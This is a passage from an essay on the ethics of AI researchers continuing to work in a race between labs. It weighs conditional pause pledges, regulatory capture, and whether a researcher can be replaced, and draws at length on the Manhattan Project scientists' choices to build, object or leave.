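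*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, contains a draft of such a pledge. Signers would stop advancing AI models for a set number of months, but only if a set number of employees at every frontier developer worldwide also signed. They could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or go to the office but refuse to work on anything except safety.

Suppose that Ruth and nine colleagues are the only people who can carry out a training run, and that it needs at least five of them, so it stops if six of them stop working. Anyone who stops loses six months' pay. If Ruth stops alone, she loses the money and the run continues. All ten consider a pledge to stop for six months if at least six of them sign.

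| Colleagues who sign, apart from Ruth | If Ruth signs | If Ruth doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | Nobody stops, and she loses no pay | Nobody stops |
| Exactly five | The run stops because of her, and she loses six months' pay | Nobody stops |
| Six or more | The run stops anyway, and she loses six months' pay | The run stops, and she keeps her pay |

The pledge protects Ruth from stopping alone, but she may still have a reason not to sign. If she expects six colleagues to sign, she can get the halt without committing to it herself, and if too many people reason this way, the pledge fails. A threshold of ten would make every signature essential, but then any one person could block the halt.

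If each colleague independently has a 50% chance of signing, there is about a 25% chance that exactly five will sign and a 25% chance that six or more will. Signing therefore gives Ruth a 25% chance of causing the halt and a 50% chance of losing six months' pay, an average loss of three months' pay. Signing is worth it for her if she would give up slightly more than a year's pay to bring about the halt. Someone who thinks the model might kill everyone should value a useful halt at far more than that.

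Real signers would face other risks. Ruth's manager might hold the pledge against her even if it never takes effect. If six people signed and two broke their word, four would give up their pay while the run continued with the other six researchers. The proposal would protect signers by publishing only the number at each organisation and hiding the organisations' names, but this secrecy also makes it harder to check that the signatures are real. Ruth's employer could also hire from the 200 people able to replace her, and if it can fill six vacancies within a month, six signatures would achieve very little. A pledge therefore has to cover the people who might take the jobs, or last for less time than it takes to hire them.

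Companies could make similar promises. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026) describes a march in San Francisco in July 2026 where protesters wanted the chief executive of every major AI developer to commit publicly to pausing if every other major developer credibly did the same. SFist (2026) quotes the organisers as saying that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had already said he would be open to a conditional pause. A chief executive who made this promise would risk little, because the company would never have to stop alone. But the condition works like the threshold of ten on a larger scale, and one Chinese or American company could prevent the pause by refusing.

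### Signing and carrying on

By Lawford-Smith's standard, *Pacing the Frontier* is a small but real step towards collective action. The signers have shown one another that many of them want a way to slow down, but none of them has promised to use it. Signing also carried little risk, particularly for employees whose companies endorsed the statement, so it is weak evidence of the readiness that Aas requires. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers left their names off the public list, which suggests that some people saw some risk in signing.

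The statement also leaves open what Ruth should do until there is a joint halt. The friend beside the broken-down car does no harm while she waits for the others, whereas Ruth spends the time building the thing she wants to stop. In another of Lawford-Smith's examples, which is closer to Ruth's situation, a hundred people, unaware of one another, each drop litter into a small lake until the pollution kills the fish. Lawford-Smith denies that they were responsible as a group for killing the fish, but she holds each of them responsible for littering. If Ruth's work is wrong in the way littering is, wanting a joint halt doesn't make it right. She still needs the replaceability argument or the worse-actor argument to defend the work she does in the meantime.

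*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra within the previous week. He wasn't contradicting himself, since his words allow a little more scaling. But a person who expects that AI development will soon need to slow down has a strong reason to spend his working hours on ways to slow it. OpenAI had paused parts of its model development after the Hugging Face break-in, so a company evidently has some freedom to stop alone, at least for a while.

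Senior people also have a duty to do more than sign. Ruth can only press her employer to make a conditional promise, while Amodei can make one on Anthropic's behalf. His signature as one employee among a thousand is useful, but he has much less need than the others to join a group that can act, because he already runs one.

### Handing the problem to governments

The signers have good reasons to involve a government. Competing companies that agree to limit what they build may break antitrust law, as Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out. A company can't easily check what its rivals are training, and no American company can bind a Chinese one. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued on democratic grounds that companies shouldn't decide by themselves how fast such a powerful technology arrives.

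But some lawmakers wanted the companies to act first. In a letter dated that September on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. If employees wait for Washington while lawmakers wait for the companies, each side is using the other's inaction as an excuse, which Goodin ruled out. When Schulman signed, he avoided this by saying he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

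### Rules that only large companies can afford

A more cynical explanation is that large AI companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. Regulatory capture is the economists' term for an industry shaping the rules meant to control it for its own benefit. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on audits, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to close.

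Some of the signers share this worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit conflicted" because he firmly opposes regulatory capture. Luke Drago, who signed as an employee of Thinking Machines, warned that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced systems into private use by a select few.

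The companies' behaviour gives the suspicion some support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Willison notes that Amodei called in the same month for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amodei's stated concern was misuse and authoritarian governments, but a crackdown would also make it harder for cheaper competitors to catch up with Anthropic.

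However, a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, and the statement doesn't yet propose any rule. A future rule would favour the largest companies if it required costly paperwork from every developer. But a temporary limit on the largest training runs would restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first and give smaller companies time to catch up, unless the leaders could keep using their best models in private while the limit stopped anyone else from building one as good.

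## What the atomic scientists chose and what they could refuse

The physicists and chemists who built the atomic bomb left letters, petitions, memoirs and secret recordings, so their reasons are easier to check than those of most weapons researchers. Between them, they made every version of the argument that they had no choice. They started because someone worse might get the bomb first. Later, some of them said that such weapons were coming whatever they did, that their country would be in danger if it stopped, or that refusing would hurt their careers. Historians now know enough about the German and Soviet projects of the time to say which of these claims were true.

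### The fear of a German bomb

On 2 August 1939, a month before the war, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that he had prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In the letter, reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, though this was "much less certain". One such bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. According to the Library of Congress (2020), he suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, hinted that they needed money, and pointed out that the United States had no good uranium ore. He didn't ask Roosevelt to build a bomb. The letter reached Roosevelt that October.

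Einstein (1939) gave his evidence about Germany in the last paragraph of his letter. He had heard that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that the son of von Weizsäcker, a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. This evidence was thin, but it is hard to think of a better case for the worse-actor argument. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only the previous winter, and if the fear was right, Hitler would have the bomb.

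Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, came to the same conclusion slowly. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (1989), he described months of torment over whether to work on a bomb. In August 1939 he went back to Poland and asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no errors in his calculations. Wertenstein wouldn't tell him what to do, but said he would not do such work himself. Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat took a plan to James Chadwick, who led the Liverpool team. He reasoned that Hitler would not dare to use a bomb if his enemies had one too.

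American fears peaked in 1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about Germany and was assuming that its scientists were as capable and determined as his own, an assumption that helped his case for speeding up the work. The same month, German scientists told Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that with their existing resources they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb. Germany then dropped the idea, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945). The Americans were only just moving from research to production, so most of the Manhattan Project took place after Germany had given up on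 building a bomb.

The Allies learned gradually that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied early in 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there was a definite possibility that it was wrong. By June the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was describing the race with Germany to congressmen in the past tense. In November Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, examined captured papers and laboratories and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves still wanted confirmation, which he got in the spring of 1945, when the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials.

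Groves thought the possibility of a German bomb project was enough reason to start, but he wanted near certainty that there wasn't one before stopping. That was defensible while Hitler was still fighting, because the Germans could have had a secret project that the Allies hadn't detected. It also meant that the Americans could keep racing long after the race had probably ended, and that Groves, who ran their project, decided what counted as proof. Saunders, comparing the project with his time at OpenAI, suspects that the Americans could have found out sooner. He also thinks they had other ways to keep Hitler from getting a bomb. The Allies sabotaged the production of heavy water, which the German project needed, in occupied Norway. Many of the scientists who could have built a bomb had already moved to the United States, and he wonders whether attracting such scientists would have been enough.

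The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. He couldn't have known that in 1939, so his ignorance is a good excuse. The excuse is weaker for anyone who had heard by the end of 1944 that the Germans had failed and was still working on the bomb.

### What the Germans said at Farm Hall

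From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded them. On 6 August a British officer told Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. Hahn said he felt personally responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths, and he needed a good deal of alcohol before he could face dinner. His discovery had made the bomb possible, but he was hardly to blame for what other people did with it.

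His companions argued about why they hadn't built a bomb themselves. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son mentioned in Einstein's letter, said the physicists hadn't wanted to, on principle. Hahn replied that he didn't believe it, though he was thankful they had failed. Werner Heisenberg, the project's most eminent physicist, said that in 1942 they wouldn't have had the moral courage to ask the government for 120,000 workers. Erich Bagge recalled a meeting in September 1939 where one senior physicist had said that if there was the slightest chance of success, "it must be done".

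In *Bomb Apologetics*, Bernstein and Cassidy regard the story of a refusal on principle as self-serving. Von Weizsäcker had voluntarily given the army his idea for a bomb fuel. Heisenberg admitted to Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and his guess that night, about a ton, was far too high. In 1959 another of the ten, Max von Laue, wrote that the group had worked out its version of events over meals after Hiroshima, and that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view. In *War on Heisenberg*, in the London Review of Books, Max Perutz takes the same recordings as further evidence that the Germans were reluctant to build a bomb. They may have been reluctant, since Hahn and Heisenberg both said in private that they had not wanted Hitler to win. But people who think a bomb can't be built in time have not yet had to refuse to build one.

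Walther Gerlach, the project's chief administrator, wept in his room because the Americans had built the bomb first. When Hahn said he was glad Germany had not dropped the first bomb, Gerlach answered, "You cannot prevent its development." He may have been right in the long run, but his own project had just shown how much depended on what governments and scientists decided. Germany, where fission was discovered, ended the war without even a working reactor.

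### Rotblat leaves

In January 1944, Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The size of the project soon convinced him that Germany was unlikely to manage anything similar while it was losing a war. That March, over dinner at Chadwick's house, Groves stunned him by remarking that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Hitler. Rotblat also talked often with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. By Rotblat's account, Chadwick told him in October of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave a few days later.

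Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that security officers then produced a thick file claiming that he planned to fly to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. He could show that their agents had invented conversations, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They threatened to arrest him if he did, according to The New York Review of Books. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back. He then gave up his line of research and spent the rest of his academic career on medical physics.

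Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the authorities partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, Groves feared that foreigners would take secrets home, and Chadwick had diplomatic reasons for wanting only British citizens on his team. Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on Britain's own bomb. He didn't publish his account until 1985, and he said then that he had left out personal matters of some importance. Still, the timing supports his account, since he stayed for months after Groves's remark and asked to leave within days of the news about Germany.

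Los Alamos tested a bomb in July 1945, and there is no sign that losing Rotblat delayed it, so he was replaceable as far as the schedule went. But Glover thought a refusal could also matter by influencing colleagues. Security officers prevented that in Rotblat's case, and his colleagues gave him a farewell party without knowing why he was leaving.

### Why almost nobody else left

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for moral reasons before the bomb was ready. He drew on conversations from before and long after he left to explain why others who had joined because of Germany stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others were persuaded that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Still others agreed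 that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. Rotblat thought that these scientists were the minority with a social conscience, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

None of the reasons on Rotblat's list is that somebody else would have built the bomb. Saving lives in Japan is a justification, but people adopted it after the original one had gone. Fear for one's career is a weak excuse for helping to build a weapon that could destroy a city. Curiosity explains why the scientists wanted to stay, but it neither justifies nor excuses staying, and it doesn't show that they had no choice.

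The new justification also changed the purpose of the work, even though a physicist at Los Alamos could go on doing the same calculations. A bomb built to deter Hitler was not meant to be used, but Japan had no bomb to deter. Rotblat told Makhijani, a critic of nuclear weapons, that the scientists had never had any idea the bomb would be used against Japan. Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had told him in June 1943 that the project's emphasis would shift if Japan became the target.

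Some of those who stayed may not have known that the German threat had gone. Stan Norris, who has written a book about Groves, says in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit the news to keep the scientists working. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908* also points to the secrecy at Los Alamos and the way staff lost touch with people outside, which would have made doubts easier to ignore. But everybody knew that Germany had surrendered on 8 May 1945, ten weeks before the test, and work at the laboratory continued.

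Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist at Los Alamos, wrote in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945) that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, because the things he and his colleagues were working on were so terrible that no protest would save their souls. He said he had worked on the bomb "because the problems interested me". He wrote that a sense of duty could have kept him out of such work but could not have got him into it against his inclinations. He also argued that having worked out "this dreadful thing" by accident gave scientists no special right to decide how to use it. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, who would first have to know the facts. Using the bomb in combat, he suggested, might even be the best way to convince them that another war would be fatal.

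Teller had a point about democracy, since nobody had elected the physicists. But the people did not know the bomb existed, so leaving the decision to them meant, in practice, leaving it to a few officials. He was also arguing about how to use the bomb, when he could equally have asked whether he should keep building it. He did promise to stop if Szilard could convince him the moral objections were sound.

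### Staying and objecting

On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton took the news back to his laboratory in Chicago, which had finished most of its work on the project. Seven scientists there, led by the German émigré James Franck, wrote a reply within days.

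In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. America could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up if others joined in supervising a ban. They argued that a surprise attack would make that offer hard to believe. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. Secrecy couldn't prevent this, because scientists everywhere knew the basic facts, and buying up the world's uranium couldn't prevent it either.

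Franck and his colleagues also argued that if no agreement was possible and an arms race was inevitable, the United States had every reason to delay the start of the race as long as it could, and so should not reveal the bomb by using it. They saw that whoever is ahead in a race that nobody will win may do better to delay it, though people usually offer inevitability as a reason to hurry.

Four senior scientists who advised the government rejected the idea of a demonstration. Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Military censors later inked out some of the Franck Report's sentences, even in the copy in the National Archives.

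Szilard next tried a petition. His draft of 3 July, which asked the president not to use atomic bombs at all in the current phase of the war, got 59 signatures in Chicago. He toned it down to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated 17 July and was signed by 70 people, from Szilard, the chief physicist, to research assistants and a technician. It asked the president not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

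In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, sent with the earlier draft of the petition, Szilard (1945) rejected the excuse that protest is useless. Many of his colleagues blamed ordinary Germans for not speaking out against the Nazis. Those Germans could say that protest would have done no good, but Szilard found this defence hardly acceptable even from people who would have risked their lives, whereas the scientists in Chicago risked only the displeasure of their superiors. He admitted that the petition had little chance of changing anything, but thought it important that the scientists go on record.

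Szilard's petition had less chance of success than he knew. The army stopped people from circulating it at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, saying it revealed that a usable bomb existed. Teller never circulated it at Los Alamos. He said many years later that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of having listened, but in his letter to Szilard he gave his own reasons and didn't mention Oppenheimer. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the final version passed slowly up the chain of command to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to Stimson then filed it as secret, and President Truman never saw it.

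Groves had the Chicago scientists polled. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in the most effective military way, according to *Unexpected Opposition*, while 46% preferred a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. He withheld those figures too. After the war he looked for evidence that Szilard had broken the law, and found none. Officials drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important". Few of the signers went on working on weapons. Some couldn't get security clearance and others no longer wanted it, so it is hard to say how much signing harmed them.

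The petition was weak partly because it came so late. It was dated 17 July, the day after Los Alamos tested a bomb. Before the test, the government needed the scientists, and they could have held up the project if enough of them had stopped work together, but they kept working. After the test it needed them much less, so they had lost most of their power over the outcome by the time they objected in large numbers.

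### Meitner and Kapitsa

Lise Meitner refused to work on the bomb from the start. She was an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent who had worked with Hahn in Berlin for decades before fleeing to Sweden in 1938. She and her nephew Otto Frisch then worked out that Hahn's results meant the uranium nucleus had split. When she was invited in 1943 to join Frisch and other British scientists at Los Alamos, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!", according to Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes*.

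Allied scientists still took the German threat seriously when Meitner refused, so she rejected the worse-actor argument when it looked most convincing. Her refusal made no visible difference to the project. If it had, and Germany had been close to a bomb, a consequentialist would have had a serious objection to it. She took no part in the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and her refusal didn't help Hitler. She couldn't have been sure of that outcome, and nothing suggests that her decision depended on it.

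Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's leading physicists, had much more to fear. He had worked in Cambridge until 1934, when Stalin's government stopped him from going back after a visit home. In August 1945 Stalin put him on the committee in charge of the Soviet bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. That autumn Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score, and asked to leave the committee. He was allowed to leave in December. The following year he lost his institute as well, and he spent the rest of Stalin's life at his country house, doing experiments in an outbuilding. By most accounts Stalin stopped Beria from doing anything worse to him.

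In his letters to Stalin, Kapitsa objected to Beria's contempt for scientists and to copying the Americans when the Soviet Union might find a cheaper method of its own. The letters do not read as a moral refusal to build the bomb, though people sometimes describe his leaving the project that way. His case does show that even under Stalin a famous physicist could leave the project and live. A less famous physicist could not have counted on that, and would have had a far stronger plea of duress than any American scientist.

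### How much sooner the Soviet bomb came

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and about when the Franck Report had predicted. The bomb was nearly a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed the design to Soviet intelligence.

The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so the spies saved them about two years. Other historians estimate a smaller saving, because the Soviet project also had to wait for enough uranium, which Fuchs could not supply. In 1951 the Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design, so they evidently didn't depend on the stolen design for long.

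These estimates cover only what the spies contributed, but the Manhattan Project also helped Stalin in ways that required no spying. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and within days the American government published an official report that described in general terms how its scientists had made the materials. Stalin had had a small project since 1943, but he ordered an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. Nobody can say confidently how long he would have waited otherwise. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein were thinking about one worse actor, Hitler, but the bomb they hoped would protect the world from him also led to Stalin getting one sooner.

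### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started an argument in Washington about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to trigger nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, met to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, thought nobody should ever build it, because a weapon of that size could hardly be used without exterminating civilians. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light, and wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to develop one. Other countries would be able to detect any test that broke the pledge.

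The committee expected the main objection to be that America had to build the hydrogen bomb if the Soviets were going to build one anyway. The majority replied that an American hydrogen bomb wouldn't stop the Soviets from making theirs, and that if the Soviets ever used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. This was a good answer, because a rival's plan to build a weapon doesn't by itself oblige a country to build one too. The country would also have to be worse off as the only one without the weapon, and the majority denied that America would be.

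Teller, Lawrence and the military chiefs thought it would be. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three chief advisers on the hydrogen bomb for about seven minutes. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who had worked on the issue, the president asked whether the Russians could build one. When they said yes, he replied that in that case there was no choice.

He was right about the Russians, who had already been working on a hydrogen bomb for more than a year. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken any American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead regardless. But Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that Truman did have a choice. The United States was so far ahead in ordinary atomic bombs that it could have waited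 for a Soviet test and still built its own hydrogen bomb in time. So on York's account, the Soviets would have built the bomb anyway, but the United States would not have lost by holding off, at least for several years. The Americans tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviets in 1955.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb. He changed his mind in 1950, after war broke out in Korea. He later said he had thought that somebody else would do the work if he didn't, and that he might still be a force for disarmament inside Los Alamos. He said this had seemed logical, but he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

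Oppenheimer's remark about things that are "technically sweet", which Hinton used to paraphrase, comes from this episode. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a hydrogen bomb design that looked sure to work, and Oppenheimer stopped resisting. Three years later, he had to explain why at a hearing where he lost his security clearance. He said that the 1949 plan had made little technical sense, while the new one was so sweet that nobody could argue with it. He said people go ahead with such a thing and argue about what to do with it only after it has succeeded, as they had with the atomic bomb. He doubted that the committee would have written the same report in 1949 if it had known what it learned by 1951.

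Oppenheimer's testimony was an uncomfortable admission about a report that had called the weapon a threat of genocide, because the moral objection was just as strong against a bomb that worked. His testimony supports Rotblat's impression that curiosity did more to keep scientists at work than any belief that they had no choice.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI researchers often compare themselves with these scientists. According to Project Ploughshares' *AI's Oppenheimer moment?*, the film director Christopher Nolan said leading researchers had told him they saw the present as their "Oppenheimer moment". People draw opposite lessons from the comparison, so it doesn't settle much. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, concluded that America must build AI weapons to stay ahead of China.

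The closest parallel between the atomic scientists and AI researchers is in how their reasons for building can change. The atomic scientists began with good grounds to fear a German bomb, took too long to find out what Germany was doing, and had other reasons to continue by the time they knew. The same could happen to a researcher who joined a frontier developer because of one careless competitor. Rotblat in effect had a stopping condition of the kind Saunders recommends, and having one would help such a researcher too.

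She would also find it much easier to leave and to say why. Los Alamos was a secret wartime army project, and its security officers could silence Rotblat by threatening to arrest him. AI companies can't do that, although OpenAI tried something milder. Saunders writes that it had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI began to drop these agreements only after they became public. Since then, Coxon and Bengio have been able to make their case publicly, which Rotblat could not do even among his colleagues.

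Having one employer made the atomic scientists' position simpler in some ways. A physicist who left the Manhattan Project had no rival American bomb project to join, and Roosevelt or Truman could have ended the project with an order. If Ruth leaves her company, another developer will probably offer her a job, and no single person can call off the race between developers. But she can see much more of what her company's rivals are doing than Compton could in 1942, because they sell their models to the public.

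The bomb also did nothing until somebody decided to drop it, so the scientists in Chicago could build it and still hope to prevent its use. AI that may become uncontrollable could be dangerous as early as training or testing, before anyone has decided to use it. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had one comparable fear, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Saunders points out that their calculations ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt before the first test. He thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance would probably have been too high. Hubinger's personal estimate of the danger from future AI is a hundred times higher, and nobody can do a calculation like the physicists' for an advanced AI model.

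Commercial use is probably the biggest difference. An atomic bomb has only one kind of customer, while the same AI model can help a doctor, a programmer and an army. Project Ploughshares notes that Ukraine has adapted commercial image-recognition software for war. This wide market gives Ruth's employer a reason to continue that doesn't depend on its rivals. The Manhattan Project lost its original justification when Germany surrendered, although the project continued. If every other AI developer closed tomorrow, Ruth's company would no longer be in a race, but it would still have a reason to build because it would gain their customers.

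## Would someone else build it just as soon?

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, and the work there showed no sign of slowing down. Whether AI would arrive just as soon without a particular person, company or country is also a question of fact. In December 2025 an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he felt responsible for putting humanity in danger. According to TMTPost's *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (2025), he said that science would have lost a lot of time without Newton or Einstein, but that if he hadn't been around, "things might have been delayed a week or two". He thought crediting one person with a scientific advance was nearly always nonsense.

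### One researcher

In 2023, Hinton first offered "the normal excuse" that someone else would have done the work. A commenter in *Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that Hinton was one of the few people who definitely couldn't say that.

His record gives each of them some support. Hinton is known for a 1986 paper on backpropagation, a way of training a neural network by tracing its errors backwards. But Paul Werbos had described a version in a 1974 thesis, and Yann LeCun and David Parker each published one around 1985. In 2011, a year before Hinton and his students built their image-recognising network, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Switzerland won a road-sign recognition contest with a similar network. Yet at the main image-recognition contest of 2012, Hinton's team had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. A year later, after seeing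 the approach work, most of the leading entrants used it. Without Hinton, that step seems more likely to have been delayed by a year or so than by a fortnight, though other researchers might have made up some of the time later.

Sociologists were collecting evidence for Hinton's view long before he was born. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. One was calculus, which Leibniz developed independently of Newton, Hinton's example of an irreplaceable scientist. Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that independent discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have only one author because rivals gave up when somebody else published first. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in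 detail and found that 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

These lists can't show how often someone else would have made a discovery, because they leave out every discovery that nobody repeated. They are also weaker evidence for "just as soon" than for "sooner or later". Merton reported in 1963 that about a fifth of his multiples fell within a year of each other and about a third were ten or more years apart. Many of those gaps date from times when scientists heard little of one another's work, whereas AI researchers can read a new paper on the day it appears. Even so, if a researcher had not had an idea, someone else might have taken another ten years to reach it.

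Merton still thought individual scientists mattered. He counted at least 32 discoveries that the physicist Lord Kelvin and others had made independently, and found that the others numbered about 30. No single person could have replaced Kelvin in all of these discoveries, even though someone else could have made each one.

### What employers pay

Pay also suggests that AI companies consider some researchers hard to replace, since an employer has little reason to offer one person a fortune if the next candidate is just as good. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, for about $250 million over four years.

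But such offers measure what a researcher is worth to the buyer, which may be much more than they add to the field. If Meta hires someone from OpenAI, OpenAI loses roughly what Meta gains, and the most capable model may appear no sooner than it would have anyway. The largest offers also went to very few people. Other researchers can still use their pay to test the excuse that someone else would build it just as soon. If Ruth's employer gave her several million dollars to turn down a rival's offer, it probably doesn't believe it could replace her within a month, and she has a reason to doubt it too.

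### When AI does part of the research

Ruth's replacement might be an AI system rather than a person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month that autumn.

The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR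 had found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Using AI for more of the work does not necessarily make each researcher matter less. METR found that people at Anthropic still use AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Anthropic's most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. If AI does more of the remaining work, each of those decisions directs more of it, so a good decision is worth more.

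Suppose AI makes Ruth and her likely replacement both twice as productive. The gap in progress between them doubles, but if the whole field also moves twice as fast, that gap still amounts to the same number of days. Whether Ruth becomes easier or harder to replace depends on which of them AI helps more. A tool that writes excellent code for anybody makes her easier to replace if her strength is writing code, but harder to replace if her strength is choosing experiments, because she can try more of her ideas.

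Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered those guesses very weak evidence. But even if they are too high by half, the company as a whole sped up much less than its employees felt they did, so something other than their working speed is limiting its progress. If the limit is computing power, losing a fast programmer slows the company only a little, while losing someone who knows which experiments to run could slow it a lot.

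METR also saw signs that AI would soon do more research without human help. If AI eventually does all of it, almost any researcher could leave without delaying anything. So the people whose refusal would make a difference today may not have that influence for long.

### An example with numbers

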